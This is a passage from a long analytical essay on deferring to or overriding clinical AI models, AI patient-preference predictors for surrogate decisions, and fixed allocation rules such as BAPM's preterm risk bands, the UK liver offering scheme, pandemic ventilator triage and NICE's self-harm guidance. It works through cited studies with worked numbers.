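- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or
- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

The arithmetic supports the first two conditions. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases overall but in 60% of cases involving stem-cell transplants. Doctors who override it for every transplant patient will correct more errors than they add, at least for yes-or-no questions.

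The third condition could apply very often. The two equally accurate models in the earlier example gave different probabilities for half of the patients. A doctor who consulted both would have to reconsider whether to defer in half of her cases, and the condition would not help her choose between the two probabilities.

The fourth is too easy to meet if doctors treat it as permission to override. Suppose a doctor knows something that the model lacks in 200 of 1,000 cases, and the model is wrong in 20 of those 200. Overriding all 200 would correct 20 errors but replace 180 right answers with wrong ones. Lange asks the doctor only to weigh the new reason, and a doctor who weighed it well would usually stay with the model. The rule doesn't specify how strong the reason must be, but if both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding makes sense only when the reason raises the chance that the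 model is wrong from 5% to more than 50%. Meehl's broken leg would meet that threshold, but a vague impression that the patient is a fighter probably would not.

The total evidence view is right about an ideal reasoner, who never expects to do worse by considering more information. But real people can do worse, as did the participants who judged hotel reviews. They scored 69% using their own opinions and would have scored 73% if they had ignored them. A doctor can agree with Lange about which reasons count and still follow a strict rule of deference, because she knows she weighs those reasons badly.

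Both sides also worry about doctors losing their skills. Lange thinks that weighing the AI's output against their own reasons will help experts stay competent. Emanuel and colleagues treat the loss of skill as one more reason to expect AI alone to do better. If doctors' skills decline, their overrides will get worse, but hospitals will still need people who can notice when a model fails. Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will need skilled doctors during power cuts and cyberattacks. One compromise would be for doctors to practice by recording their own estimates before seeing the model's, without changing a patient's treatment every time the two differ.

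### Handling a disagreement

Clinicians need a procedure for when they disagree with a model. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss three proposals: defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask another doctor. They test the proposals on an invented case of a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI recommends a full dose of a blood thinner. The doctor would rather monitor the patient without treatment, partly because the patient is afraid of bleeding.

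When a doctor and an AI system disagree about treatment, deferring to the AI could mean ignoring the patient's fear, while routinely overruling it would lose what it can contribute. A second doctor might take too long to arrive or might recommend a third treatment. Pozzi and colleagues argue that people don't always need to settle such disagreements by choosing one side. For example, the doctor might reconsider and prescribe a shorter course of the drug. In intensive care, a time-limited trial can serve a similar purpose.

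Compromise is not always possible, however. The philosophers Kempt and Nagel would require a second doctor's opinion whenever an AI contradicts the first doctor's diagnosis, and their proposal deserves fairer consideration than Pozzi and colleagues give it. Suppose the model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and the first doctor disagrees with it in 30 of those 50 and in 95 of the 950 it gets right.

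| Rule | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 0 | 0 | 950 |
| Follow the first doctor | 30 | 95 | 885 |
| Override only if an independent second doctor agrees with the first | 18 | 10 | 958 |
| The same, but the second doctor tends to back the first | 24 | 48 | 926 |

In this example, the independent second doctor and the first are equally accurate. Each alone is less accurate than the model, but overriding the model only when both disagree with it gives the best result. This benefit depends on the second doctor forming an opinion before hearing the first doctor's. If the second doctor backs the first in 24 of the 30 good overrides and 48 of the 95 bad ones, always following the model is better than using this rule. The rule would require 125 second opinions for every 1,000 patients, so a hospital might reserve it for decisions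 as serious as withdrawing a ventilator.

A less burdensome option is to require doctors to explain why they overrode a more accurate model, but not why they followed it. Pozzi and colleagues attribute a version of this to Bjerring and Busch. In the same example, suppose doctors must name a fact the model lacked, and this deters 80 of the 95 bad overrides and 10 of the 30 good ones. The remaining overrides correct 20 errors and introduce 15, a small gain. If the requirement deters half of each kind, overrides still do more harm than good. Pozzi and colleagues object that experienced doctors often know things they find hard to put into words, so the requirement could deter good overrides too.

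Doctors may already feel pressure from the courts to defer to AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes mock trials about radiologists who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Jurors sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the problem than if the AI had missed it too. Fewer jurors ruled against the doctor when they learned the AI's error rate. If doctors defer mainly to avoid being sued, they may also fail to overrule the AI when doing so would have saved a patient.

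A hospital needs to apply these rules only when a disagreement would change the decision. If the model estimates the woman's chance of survival at 8% and her doctor thinks it is 25%, treatment continues either way. A second opinion would be most useful if the doctor thinks it is 2%, because overriding the model would then mean withdrawing the ventilator.

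## Who speaks for a patient who cannot decide

Doctors and models can estimate a patient's chance of survival, but their estimates don't show how much the patient values survival. A patient who is awake and thinking clearly can decide that for herself if someone tells her the chance. The woman on the ventilator can't, so her daughter has to speak for her. Researchers are developing software to predict what patients who can't decide would have chosen.

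### Telling patients about the estimate

For *Ethical considerations in implementing AI for mortality prediction in the emergency department* (2023), Petersson, Vincent and colleagues interviewed 18 doctors, nurses and managers at two Swedish emergency departments. The regional authority had developed a model to predict unexpected death within 30 days of a visit, but the staff had not yet used it. Some compared its estimate to a death sentence. One imagined colleagues deciding not to bother treating a patient they thought would not survive long. Another worried that hospitals would send people home to die instead of admitting them.

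Staff also hoped that the model would spare some patients a last trip to hospital and a death in an ambulance or an X-ray room. One thought it would make difficult things easier to say to patients, especially for younger doctors. These interviews show what staff expected, but the researchers did not ask patients whether they would want to know.

The staff questioned whether to run the model automatically on everyone, including people who had come in with a minor problem. They also did not think the score belonged in the electronic record, where patients could read it online. But a score left out of the record could still influence a doctor, and that influence would be harder for the patient to challenge and for the hospital to trace when it later checked the model.

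The distress a prediction causes is a reason to disclose it carefully. In *Breaking bad news in the era of artificial intelligence and algorithmic medicine*, Post, Badea and colleagues (2022) used Jeremy Bentham's method of weighing pleasures against pains to consider whether doctors should tell patients that death is imminent. On a scale from −1 to 1, they scored the intensity of the experience at −0.9. They scored its duration at 0, partly because a patient who isn't told may grow bewildered and lose trust in the doctor as symptoms worsen. They describe the scores as mainly illustrative.

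The example from Post and colleagues assumes that death is nearly certain, so the patient has few decisions to make about survival. But the man who hated the ventilator would refuse treatment at an 8% chance of survival and accept it at 25%, so he needs the estimate to choose. Post and colleagues themselves think the duty to disclose is stronger when a condition is treatable, and they want doctors to present predictions as probabilities.

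Some patients don't want a number. A doctor can respect that and still ask how small a chance they would want to take. Using an estimate without telling the patient it exists is harder to justify. If a clinic uses an undisclosed estimate to choose whom to talk to first, the patient loses little, because she can still say what she wants. But if a hospital uses one to decide which treatments to offer, it has applied a treatment threshold to her without letting her object.

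### What a surrogate has to decide

Surrogates usually follow one of the two standards that *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes. Under substituted judgement, the surrogate makes the choice the patient would have made, and under the best interests standard, the choice that would be best for the patient overall. The patient's known preferences matter under both standards.

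*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgement into the question of what the patient would decide in the present circumstances if she could, and the moral claim that other people ought to make the same decision for her.

Under substituted judgement, the daughter should base the decision on what her mother would want, even if she might never accept a week on a ventilator for an 8% chance of going home herself. Her mother always said she would put up with nearly anything for such a chance. If her mother had never discussed it, the daughter and the doctors would have to judge whether the chance was worth the burden to her mother, and their own values could easily affect the answer.

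### How often surrogates are wrong

Researchers usually test surrogates by describing an imaginary illness to a patient and a relative separately. The patient says which treatment they would want, and the relative tries to predict the answer. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them.

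Lamanna and Byrne (2018) write in *Should Artificial Intelligence Augment Medical Decision Making?* that surrogates who are wrong have typically projected their own wishes onto the patient. The paper also cites studies in which always predicting the most common preference was as accurate as asking a surrogate. If 68 out of 100 people would refuse a treatment, a stranger who always predicted refusal would be right about those 68 but wrong about all 32 who wanted it. Surrogates with the same overall accuracy might correctly identify some of those 32.

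A survey of nearly 6,000 people gives further evidence of projection. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports that participants, after reading about an unconscious 85-year-old with a sudden, severe illness, were more likely to recommend life-sustaining treatment if they would want it for themselves. They recommended it for 39.8% of patients with normal cognition and 21.5% of those with dementia. Dementia reduced their support by 18.6 percentage points even when the patient had left written instructions requesting treatment.

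The descriptions did not give the patient's chance of survival. Some participants may have assumed that a patient with dementia was more likely to die, while others may have thought life with dementia was worth less. Most were also not deciding for someone they loved, so the survey can't show how often real surrogates disregard written wishes.

### How families interpret survival figures

Even a surrogate who knows the patient's wishes may apply them to a different probability from the one the doctor gave. In 2012, Lucas Zier and his colleagues asked 80 surrogates in San Francisco intensive care units to interpret statements about prognosis. The surrogates took a 90% chance of survival to mean about 90%, but their median interpretation of a 5% chance was 15%. In interviews, some said they needed to stay optimistic, and others believed the patient had strengths the doctor didn't know about.

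In a 2016 study, Douglas White and his colleagues compared the survival estimates of 229 surrogates with those of the patients' doctors. In 53% of cases, the estimates differed by at least 20 percentage points. The researchers also asked surrogates to guess the doctor's estimate, which helped distinguish misunderstanding from disagreement. Often the surrogate both misjudged what the doctor thought and held a different view. Doctors ranked patients by risk better than surrogates did, with an AUC of 0.83 compared with 0.74, but surrogates still did much better than chance (0.5).

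A small reinterpretation can reverse a decision. If the wife of the man with the 17% threshold hears 8% and believes it means 18%, she will ask doctors to continue treatment, even though she knows exactly what he would accept.

Families are sometimes right to raise a doctor's estimate of survival. The European intensive care staff's low estimates were about 20 percentage points too pessimistic, so a relative who added 10 points would often have been more accurate. Adding 10 points to a well-calibrated model's estimate would make it less accurate. Doctors should therefore tell families where a number came from and ask what the family knows about the patient that might justify a different one.

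### Predicting what the patient would have chosen

A patient preference predictor estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would have wanted. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a population-based version in 2014, before AI was in wide use. According to Funer and Hempeler's *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), it would use large surveys of people's characteristics, values and answers to imaginary medical scenarios. From facts such as the patient's age, sex, education and religion, it would estimate the probability that the patient would want a particular treatment.

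A personalised patient preference predictor would be a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, social media posts, questionnaires or health records. It could give a reason along with its prediction. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who proposed this version, offer an old email as an example of such a reason in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). The man who wrote it is saddened that a friend's father can't communicate after a stroke, and says he would never want doctors to keep him alive like that. A relative could read the email and decide whether it applied.

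Neither version seems to be used in routine care. As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own.

The first machine-learning predictor appeared in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added details of personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6%. That is close to the 68% for surrogates in the 2006 review, although the two figures come from different people and questions. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who helped develop the models, had earlier criticised the personalised proposal.

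*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler personalised tool with 15 people in Singapore. Participants entered their values and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live, and said whether they would want resuscitation. After each answer, a language model made its own choice for them and gave reasons, and they said whether they agreed.

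Participants agreed with the model in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* page cites this figure in describing plans to help people who are ageing alone. But in nine of those cases, the participant had first chosen the opposite and switched after reading the model's reasons, so the model matched the original choice in only 56 cases, or 75%. Based on the published answers, predicting the majority's choice for everyone in each scenario would have matched 53. That comparison relies on majority choices known only in hindsight, but it suggests that the personal information added little.

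Predictions are also hard to test on real patients. Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a computer scientist, is developing models with data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. He acknowledges in *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* that he can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and can later confirm it. People who survived because of a treatment may be especially likely to say they wanted it. A tool that predicted "wants treatment" for everyone could therefore score well but be wrong about many of the patients who died.

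Developers also have to choose what the software should learn to predict. For *AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation* (2022), Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and colleagues interviewed staff at a Swiss university hospital, who often lacked time to find out what patients wanted and were open to help from AI. But a BMJ blog post about the project raises the question of whether such a tool should predict the resuscitation status in a patient's record or the one the patient would have wanted. These can differ if a doctor influenced the decision. In a study of prostate cancer that Lamanna and Byrne cite, the best predictor of a patient's treatment choice was the specialty of the doctor he had seen. Software trained on those choices would partly predict doctors' advice.

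### Is a correct prediction enough?

Supporters of these tools point out that surrogates make errors and that some suffer stress for years after deciding for a patient. Lamanna and Byrne suggest that a daughter who agrees to end her mother's life support might feel a little better if an algorithm had reached the same conclusion about her mother's wishes. Earp and colleagues argue that a predictor could be worthwhile even if it were no more accurate than a relative, because some patients have no relative to ask. In most cases, they want it to assist surrogates and doctors, not replace them.

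The case for using a prediction is strongest for patients who have nobody to speak for them, because otherwise a stranger must decide, perhaps with no evidence of what the patient valued. When a daughter is present, a prediction could correct her if she is mistaken, but it could also make her doubt something her mother really told her.

Critics object that predicting a patient's choice correctly is not the same as letting the patient make it. Lamanna and Byrne accept part of this objection, though they support the technology. They think the process of deciding affirms a person's autonomy, and that automating it routinely would be dehumanising. Starke and Jox argue that respecting a patient requires understanding the reasons behind a preference. Earp and colleagues reply that if a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, knowing this is useful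 even if nobody knows why.

The objection also applies to human surrogates, since a daughter's correct guess is not her mother's choice either. But if her mother chose her to decide, letting her do so respects that choice, even if the software would predict her mother's wishes more accurately. A patient could also choose in advance to rely on a predictor, which would make the objection much weaker.

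*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* raises another objection to the personalised version. If a patient left clear evidence of her wishes, relatives and doctors can use it without a prediction. If she didn't, a model trained on her messages may have little evidence to learn from. Relatives can't easily read 20 years of email, but software could still help by finding the relevant passages for them to judge, without giving a probability.

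Wishes also change. In *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Ahmad describes a "frozen self" error, in which outdated values are treated as current preferences. A patient may want aggressive treatment at first and comfort care later. Nine of the 15 people in Singapore revised at least one stated preference during a single workshop as they encountered new scenarios. Earp and colleagues point out that relatives rely on old memories too, and that software could include messages from the patient's last few weeks. *Patient preference predictors revisited* says that such tools must account for timing, setting and relationships to be useful in intensive care.

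Fairness between groups is also unsettled. Ahmad notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, which reflects both mistrust of medicine and cultural differences. In a hypothetical case, 70% of 800 patients in one group would refuse resuscitation, compared with 30% of 200 in another.

| Tool's prediction | Right in larger group | Right in smaller group | Right overall |
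|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone would refuse | 560 of 800 | 60 of 200 | 62% |
| Only the larger group would refuse | 560 of 800 | 140 of 200 | 70% |

The first tool is wrong about most people in the smaller group, and following it would deny resuscitation to 140 of them who wanted it. The second is more accurate, but it assigns each person a wish based on their group. Requiring the tool to predict refusal equally often in both groups would ignore a real difference in what people want. Ahmad argues that fairness measures should penalize wrongly predicting refusal more than wrongly predicting acceptance, because withholding resuscitation is irreversible.

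Some of these problems become smaller if the patient checks the prediction while she can still decide. Earp and colleagues discuss a proposal in which a predictor drafts a person's advance instructions and the person edits and approves them. Her approval would make the prediction her own choice, though she would still need to update it. Funer and Hempeler want more investment in digital tools that help people record their wishes. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers how predicted preferences could inform a decision about the best interests of someone who never recorded any wishes.

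### One system for both numbers

A hospital could combine a survival model with a preference predictor. If the system gave the woman an 8% chance of survival and predicted that she would accept treatment at any chance above 3%, it could recommend continuing treatment. For the man with a threshold of 17%, it would recommend stopping at the same 8% chance. A doctor might still sign the order, but nobody at the bedside would need to judge either the patient's prospects or what the patient would accept.

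The Swiss predictor estimates whether someone would want resuscitation, but not the second number, the lowest chance of success at which they would want it. The woman and the man might both have answered yes, despite their different thresholds.

The predicted preference and the survival estimate can also share an error. Suppose that doctors used to tell patients with a certain illness that they had almost no chance, and most of them refused treatment. A preference predictor trained on those refusals would predict that such patients don't want treatment, and a survival model trained on the resulting deaths would underestimate their chance of surviving with treatment. Both outputs would come from the doctors' original pessimism, even though they would seem to support each other.

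A predicted wish is uncertain, so someone must decide how much certainty is enough to stop treatment. Suppose the system puts the probability that the woman would want treatment stopped at 70%. If its developers consider it equally bad to stop against a patient's wishes and to continue against them, they will set the cut-off at 50% and the system will recommend stopping. If they consider wrongly stopping four times as bad, they will set it at 80% and the system will recommend continuing. The recommendation therefore depends on a value judgement that the developers may have made years earlier, without knowing anything about her.

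In this example, the system wrongly predicts what the woman wants because she told her daughter but never wrote it down. If the hospital follows the system without asking the daughter, the woman will die. Her death will appear to confirm the survival estimate, and nobody will be able to ask her whether the predicted wish was right. The hospital should ask the daughter what her mother wanted before showing her the prediction. In Singapore, people who read a model's reasons sometimes came to accept the opposite of what they had just chosen for themselves, and a daughter speaking for someone else may be easier to persuade.

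## Rules that fix in advance what a survival estimate may decide

Like software developers, professional bodies and health services choose cut-offs for patients they will never meet. They write rules about what should follow from a survival estimate so that staff don't have to decide afresh for each patient. Such rules govern the care of extremely premature babies and the allocation of donor livers in Britain, and many American states planned to use one to ration ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. England has the opposite kind of rule for people who have self-harmed, which tells clinicians not to use a risk score to decide who gets care. These rules mostly rely on doctors' estimates or older statistical scores, but a hospital that wanted to attach a rule to an AI estimate would face the same problems.

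### Extremely premature babies

A baby born before 27 weeks of pregnancy may die despite intensive care or survive with severe disabilities. *Perinatal Management of Extreme Preterm Birth Before 27 Weeks of Gestation* (2026), a framework from the British Association of Perinatal Medicine, sorts these babies into three bands by their risk of death or severe impairment if doctors try to keep them alive. Severe impairment includes an IQ below 55, severe cerebral palsy and blindness.

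| Risk of death or severe impairment | Care at birth | Who has the main say |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | Comfort care only | Doctors |
| 50% to 90% | Comfort care or treatment aimed at survival | Parents, jointly with doctors |
| Under 50% | Treatment aimed at survival, with regular review | Doctors |

Doctors start from the length of the pregnancy. They then adjust the risk for the baby's sex and growth, whether there is a twin, whether the mother has had steroids to help the baby's lungs, and whether the hospital has a neonatal intensive care unit. BAPM wants the most senior clinicians available to choose the band, and says electronic calculators may help them.

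The 90% line is a value judgement, like any futility cut-off. The case for a shared line is stronger for newborns than for adults, because newborns have no wishes of their own to follow. Staff at the French perinatal centre disagreed widely, so without a shared line, treatment could depend on who was on duty.

A baby's band also depends on which earlier babies doctors count. BAPM gives four survival rates for babies born at 22 weeks, and estimates that about one in three survivors has a severe impairment. Together these give the following approximate risks.

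| Babies counted | Survive to leave the neonatal unit | Risk of death or severe impairment | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive when labour began | 8% | 95% | Over 90% |
| Born alive | 10% | 93% | Over 90% |
| Given treatment aimed at survival | 20% | 87% | 50% to 90% |
| Admitted to a neonatal unit | 30% | 80% | 50% to 90% |

Doctors using either of the first two rates would not offer treatment to a typical baby born at 22 weeks, whereas the parents would have a say under either of the others. BAPM recommends the rate among babies who received treatment. In its replies to a consultation on the previous version, it reported considering this choice very carefully (BAPM, 2019). This is the right rate for deciding whether to treat, because the first two include babies who died without treatment.

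The 2019 version allowed doctors to consider treatment from 22 weeks. The number of babies born at 22 weeks who were treated and admitted to neonatal units then tripled, and the number of survivors rose from 13 in 2018–19 to 39 in 2020–21. Most of this evidence would not exist if a rule had barred doctors from treating these babies.

BAPM advises against treatment for every baby born before 22 weeks, but gestational age is itself an estimate. An early scan dates a pregnancy to within five days in 95% of cases, so a baby recorded as two days short of the limit could really be three days past it. The rule can also be partly circular. Doctors give steroids before birth only if they expect the baby's risk to be below 90%, but a baby whose mother has had no steroids is more likely to have a risk above 90%. BAPM says that before 22 weeks the risk would be over 90% even with steroids, so the circularity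 matters mainly for babies born just after that.

According to BAPM, the 2026 revision puts more emphasis on comfort care for babies in the highest band. Teams had welcomed the bands, but their feedback suggested that some were misinterpreting them. Parents and doctors can still change the plan if the baby's condition changes, and the framework does not cover stopping treatment after a baby is admitted to a neonatal unit.

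A rule for stopping treatment later would need good predictions during intensive care, and these are hard to make. *Serial Assessment of Mortality in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports severity scores calculated on set days for 285 newborns who needed ventilators in 1996–97. On every day and at every level of the score, at least as many babies survived as died, so a rule that required a 90% risk of death could never have applied on the basis of this score. By the tenth day, the average scores of survivors and non-survivors no longer differed significantly.

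Staff did somewhat better. At least one nurse or doctor predicted death on at least one day for 61 of 230 babies, and 26 of those babies (43%) survived. But of 17 babies followed up after surviving such predictions, five had died by the age of one and only three were neurologically normal. Staff were wrong about death in hospital, but they had apparently noticed that something was badly wrong with the babies. This gives some support to BAPM's decision to count severe impairment along with death, though the study is old and was not limited to extremely premature babies.

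### Donor livers

Until 2018, a donated liver in Britain usually went to the transplant centre serving the zone where the donor had died, and doctors there chose the patient by need. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* replaced this with a national ranking for most adults. It was meant to increase the years of life gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

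The ranking uses a Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how many more days a patient would live over the next five years with this particular liver than without a transplant:

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor that enter the calculation. They include the patient's age, blood results and tumour size, and the donor's age and cause of death. The most urgent patients and certain other groups get offers first. For the remaining livers, the computer then works through these steps:

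1. It chooses at random between two lists, with a 90% chance of choosing patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. The other list is for patients with less common reasons for a transplant, ranked by waiting time.
2. If it chooses the main list, it leaves out patients whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg.
3. It calculates a score for each remaining patient and ranks them, taking blood group into account.
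4. Staff offer the liver to the patient at the top, and the transplant centre has 45 minutes to respond.

The surgeon can decline the liver but can't give it to another patient on the ward. Doctors have more freedom over livers from donors who died when their heart stopped, because those livers go to a transplant centre, which chooses the patient.

Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplantation did not worsen. They compared periods before and after the scheme began, so other improvements in care may have contributed. Still, the scheme appears to have achieved much of what its designers wanted.

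It did so partly by moving livers from younger patients to older ones. The five-year limit is one reason, as this invented example shows.

| Patient | Years of life without a transplant | Years of life with one | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 2 | 40 | 38 | 3 |
| Aged 65 | 0.5 | 12 | 11.5 | 4.5 |

The younger patient would gain more than three times as many years, but the older patient gets the liver. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organisations, explains that the designers used five years because they lacked longer data.

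Researchers in Edinburgh modelled the score using data from 1,808 patients, supplemented with simulated data. Patients aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317 days, compared with 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although both groups were equally ill on three standard measures. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same, at 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger, because both figures were close to the five-year maximum of about 1,826. The difference in scores came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger.

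If those predictions are right, the older patients were in more immediate danger. But the researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data may have made the predictions inaccurate. One possible cause is that under the old system the sickest patients tended to get livers soonest, so the records contain little about how long they would have lived without one.

Under the NHS liver transplant algorithm, younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60, according to a BBC report relayed in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant through the scheme however ill they are. They cite Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist who told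 the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score highly enough for priority.

Besides the problem with age, the scheme produced scores that made little sense, as Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) pointed out in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. Patient groups report that the scheme's monitors adjusted it to correct an unintended effect on people with liver cancer. The score also ignores quality of life. In the joint response, one patient describes waiting more than three years for a liver and being too ill to work by the second year.

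NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, according to its *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*. PSC Support, a charity for people with a disease of the bile ducts, describes the September 2025 draft recommendations of a fuller review in its statement *NLOS*. They included a score based on need, no use of age without adjustment, a calculator that patients could use, and a way for patients to appeal against their priority. The charity was also concerned that changes agreed earlier had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

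The review was complete by December 2025, when Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe was one of the critics who published the letter about implausible scores.

### Ventilators in a pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states had plans for choosing between patients if ventilators ran out. They commonly ranked patients by SOFA, the organ failure score, sometimes combined with points for serious chronic illness. A triage officer or committee would apply the ranking so that doctors did not have to choose between their own patients. SOFA's designers had not intended it to predict individual deaths, but it was familiar and quick to calculate.

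Hospitals rarely had to follow such plans in full, so the evidence comes mainly from applying the score to patients whose outcomes are already known. In 2021, Robert Raschke and colleagues did this for 675 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia who were on ventilators. SOFA had an AUC of 0.59, little better than chance. Age alone had an AUC of 0.66, but many plans avoided using it because doing so seemed discriminatory.

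The score's errors also differed by race. Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues (2021) examined the records of more than 100,000 American patients with sepsis or respiratory failure and found that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. Leaving out creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function that SOFA uses, reduced this difference.

Such an error matters most near a cut-off. Suppose a plan gives ventilators first to patients with less than a 30% risk of death. A Black patient with a real risk of 27% but an estimated risk of 33% would wait behind a white patient with a real risk of 32% but an estimated risk of 28%. A triage officer who followed the plan exactly would make this mistake every time, even if they had no prejudice.

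In England, NICE published advice on critical care in March 2020 that relied partly on a frailty scale. Disability groups objected that the scale could count a stable, lifelong disability as frailty, and NICE amended the advice within days. That was much faster than the changes to the liver scheme, probably because the advice was short, public and easy to criticise before hospitals had used it much.

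### A rule against using the score

The University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* summarises NICE's 2022 guideline on self-harm. Under that guideline, clinicians should not use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who goes home. They should not sort people into low, medium and high risk for these purposes either. Instead, a mental health professional should talk to each person about what led to the self-harm, what they need and what would help keep them safe.

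The reason is that the tools predict too poorly, which is hard to fix because suicide is rare. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 people who come to hospital after self-harm die by suicide within a year, and that a scale classes 2,000 of the 10,000 as high risk, including 30 of the 50. Only 1.5% of the high-risk group die by suicide, and a hospital that offered help only to that group would turn away 20 of the 50 people who went on to die.

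An inaccurate ranking is easier to defend when patients have to be ranked somehow. The liver score makes mistakes too, but there aren't enough livers for everyone who needs one, so the health service has to choose who gets them. By contrast, it can offer an assessment to everyone who self-harms, and most of them could benefit from one whether or not they would have died.

NICE's rule also has a drawback. Staff still have to decide whom to admit and how closely to watch them, and they may rely on private impressions of risk, which may be no more accurate than the scales and are harder to check. NICE does ask professionals to consider risk as part of the assessment, but to work out what could help the person.

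### What makes a rule acceptable

People who defend fixed rules usually cite some combination of public reasons, consistency, the chance to appeal decisions and the chance to revise the rules. A BMJ blog post argues that allocation algorithms are useful partly because they require people to state their values and how much weight each should get. Doctors who choose privately between two patients may never have to do this. But publishing a list of inputs is not enough. The British liver policy names all 22 inputs, yet the patient organisations still asked for independent review of the calculation and a clear account of how much each input counts. Patients can also learn a lot without understanding the formula. Narayanan and colleagues describe one who discovered the effect of age by using an app that calculated the score.

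Consistency can also help a health service get the most benefit from scarce organs. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, more sophisticated algorithms may predict outcomes more accurately and consistently, making it more feasible to allocate organs by expected benefit. Some hospitals instead ask a committee to decide whether treatment is futile. Prince and colleagues report the criticism that this can just move the decision from one group of doctors to another, and they doubt that committees can be consistent without agreed criteria.

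However, an error in a consistent rule affects patients everywhere the rule is used. A surgeon who undervalued younger patients would harm people at one hospital, whereas the liver score affected the whole country. But such an error is also easier to detect. Because the scheme applied the same calculation to everyone, researchers could measure the effect of age from the records. Studying the reasoning of dozens of surgeons would have been much harder.

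Appeals allow for facts that the rule omits. In the United States, a transplant programme can ask a national board for an exception if a patient's score does not reflect how urgently they need a liver, and can appeal if the board refuses, according to UNOS's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board*. But every successful appeal moves someone else down the list, who has no chance to reply. An appeals board therefore needs its own rules, or patients with persistent doctors will do better than equally ill patients without them.

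A fixed rule leaves out the judgement of someone who knows the patient. The liver scheme calculates scores to five decimal places but has no input for whether a patient can still get off the sofa. PSC Support says that doctors have used their freedom to allocate the other livers to help patients who would have waited too long under the national ranking, and it wants them to keep that freedom until a fairer scheme is working. This is good evidence that individual judgement can correct a rule. But that freedom also means that a patient's chances may depend on which centre treats them, which is one of the problems the national scheme was meant to solve.

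Case-by-case judgement is easier to defend when only one patient is affected. If a doctor makes an exception for the woman with pneumonia and a bed is free, nobody else loses treatment. If another patient needs the bed, her doctor is poorly placed to choose between them, because the doctor knows one of them and has a duty to her.

### Delegating the decision or making it earlier

Although a computer selects the patient who gets the next liver offer, defenders of the scheme can argue that people made the decision earlier and the computer only applies it. A working group began comparing ways of offering livers in 2013, looking for the method with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. It recommended ranking by benefit in 2014.

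That fairly describes the choices the designers knew they were making, but not the effect on younger patients. The five-year limit was a response to missing data, and nobody appears to have decided that a 30-year-old should wait longer than an equally ill 65-year-old. If a rule's makers did not foresee an effect, nobody has decided on it, either when the rule was written or when it was applied.

Testing a rule before adopting it can let designers consider more of its effects when they decide on it. Allen and colleagues simulated how the scheme would allocate livers, using patients whose records had not been used to build the models. Simulations that measure only total deaths and survival can miss a shift between groups, so designers also need to compare results by age and illness and say openly whether they accept the differences.

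BAPM's framework splits the decision between its working group, which set the risk bands in advance, and doctors, who estimate the risk when a birth is near. An estimate of 92% rules out treatment, while 88% gives the parents a say. Doctors who disagree with the 90% line could adjust their estimates to get the result they prefer, perhaps without realising it. A model that calculated the risk would make this harder, but its developers would have to choose which babies to count, and at 22 weeks that choice can move a baby from one band to another.

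The triage officer applying a pandemic plan only adds up points. Clinicians following the self-harm guideline have more discretion, because NICE specified only what they may not rely on.

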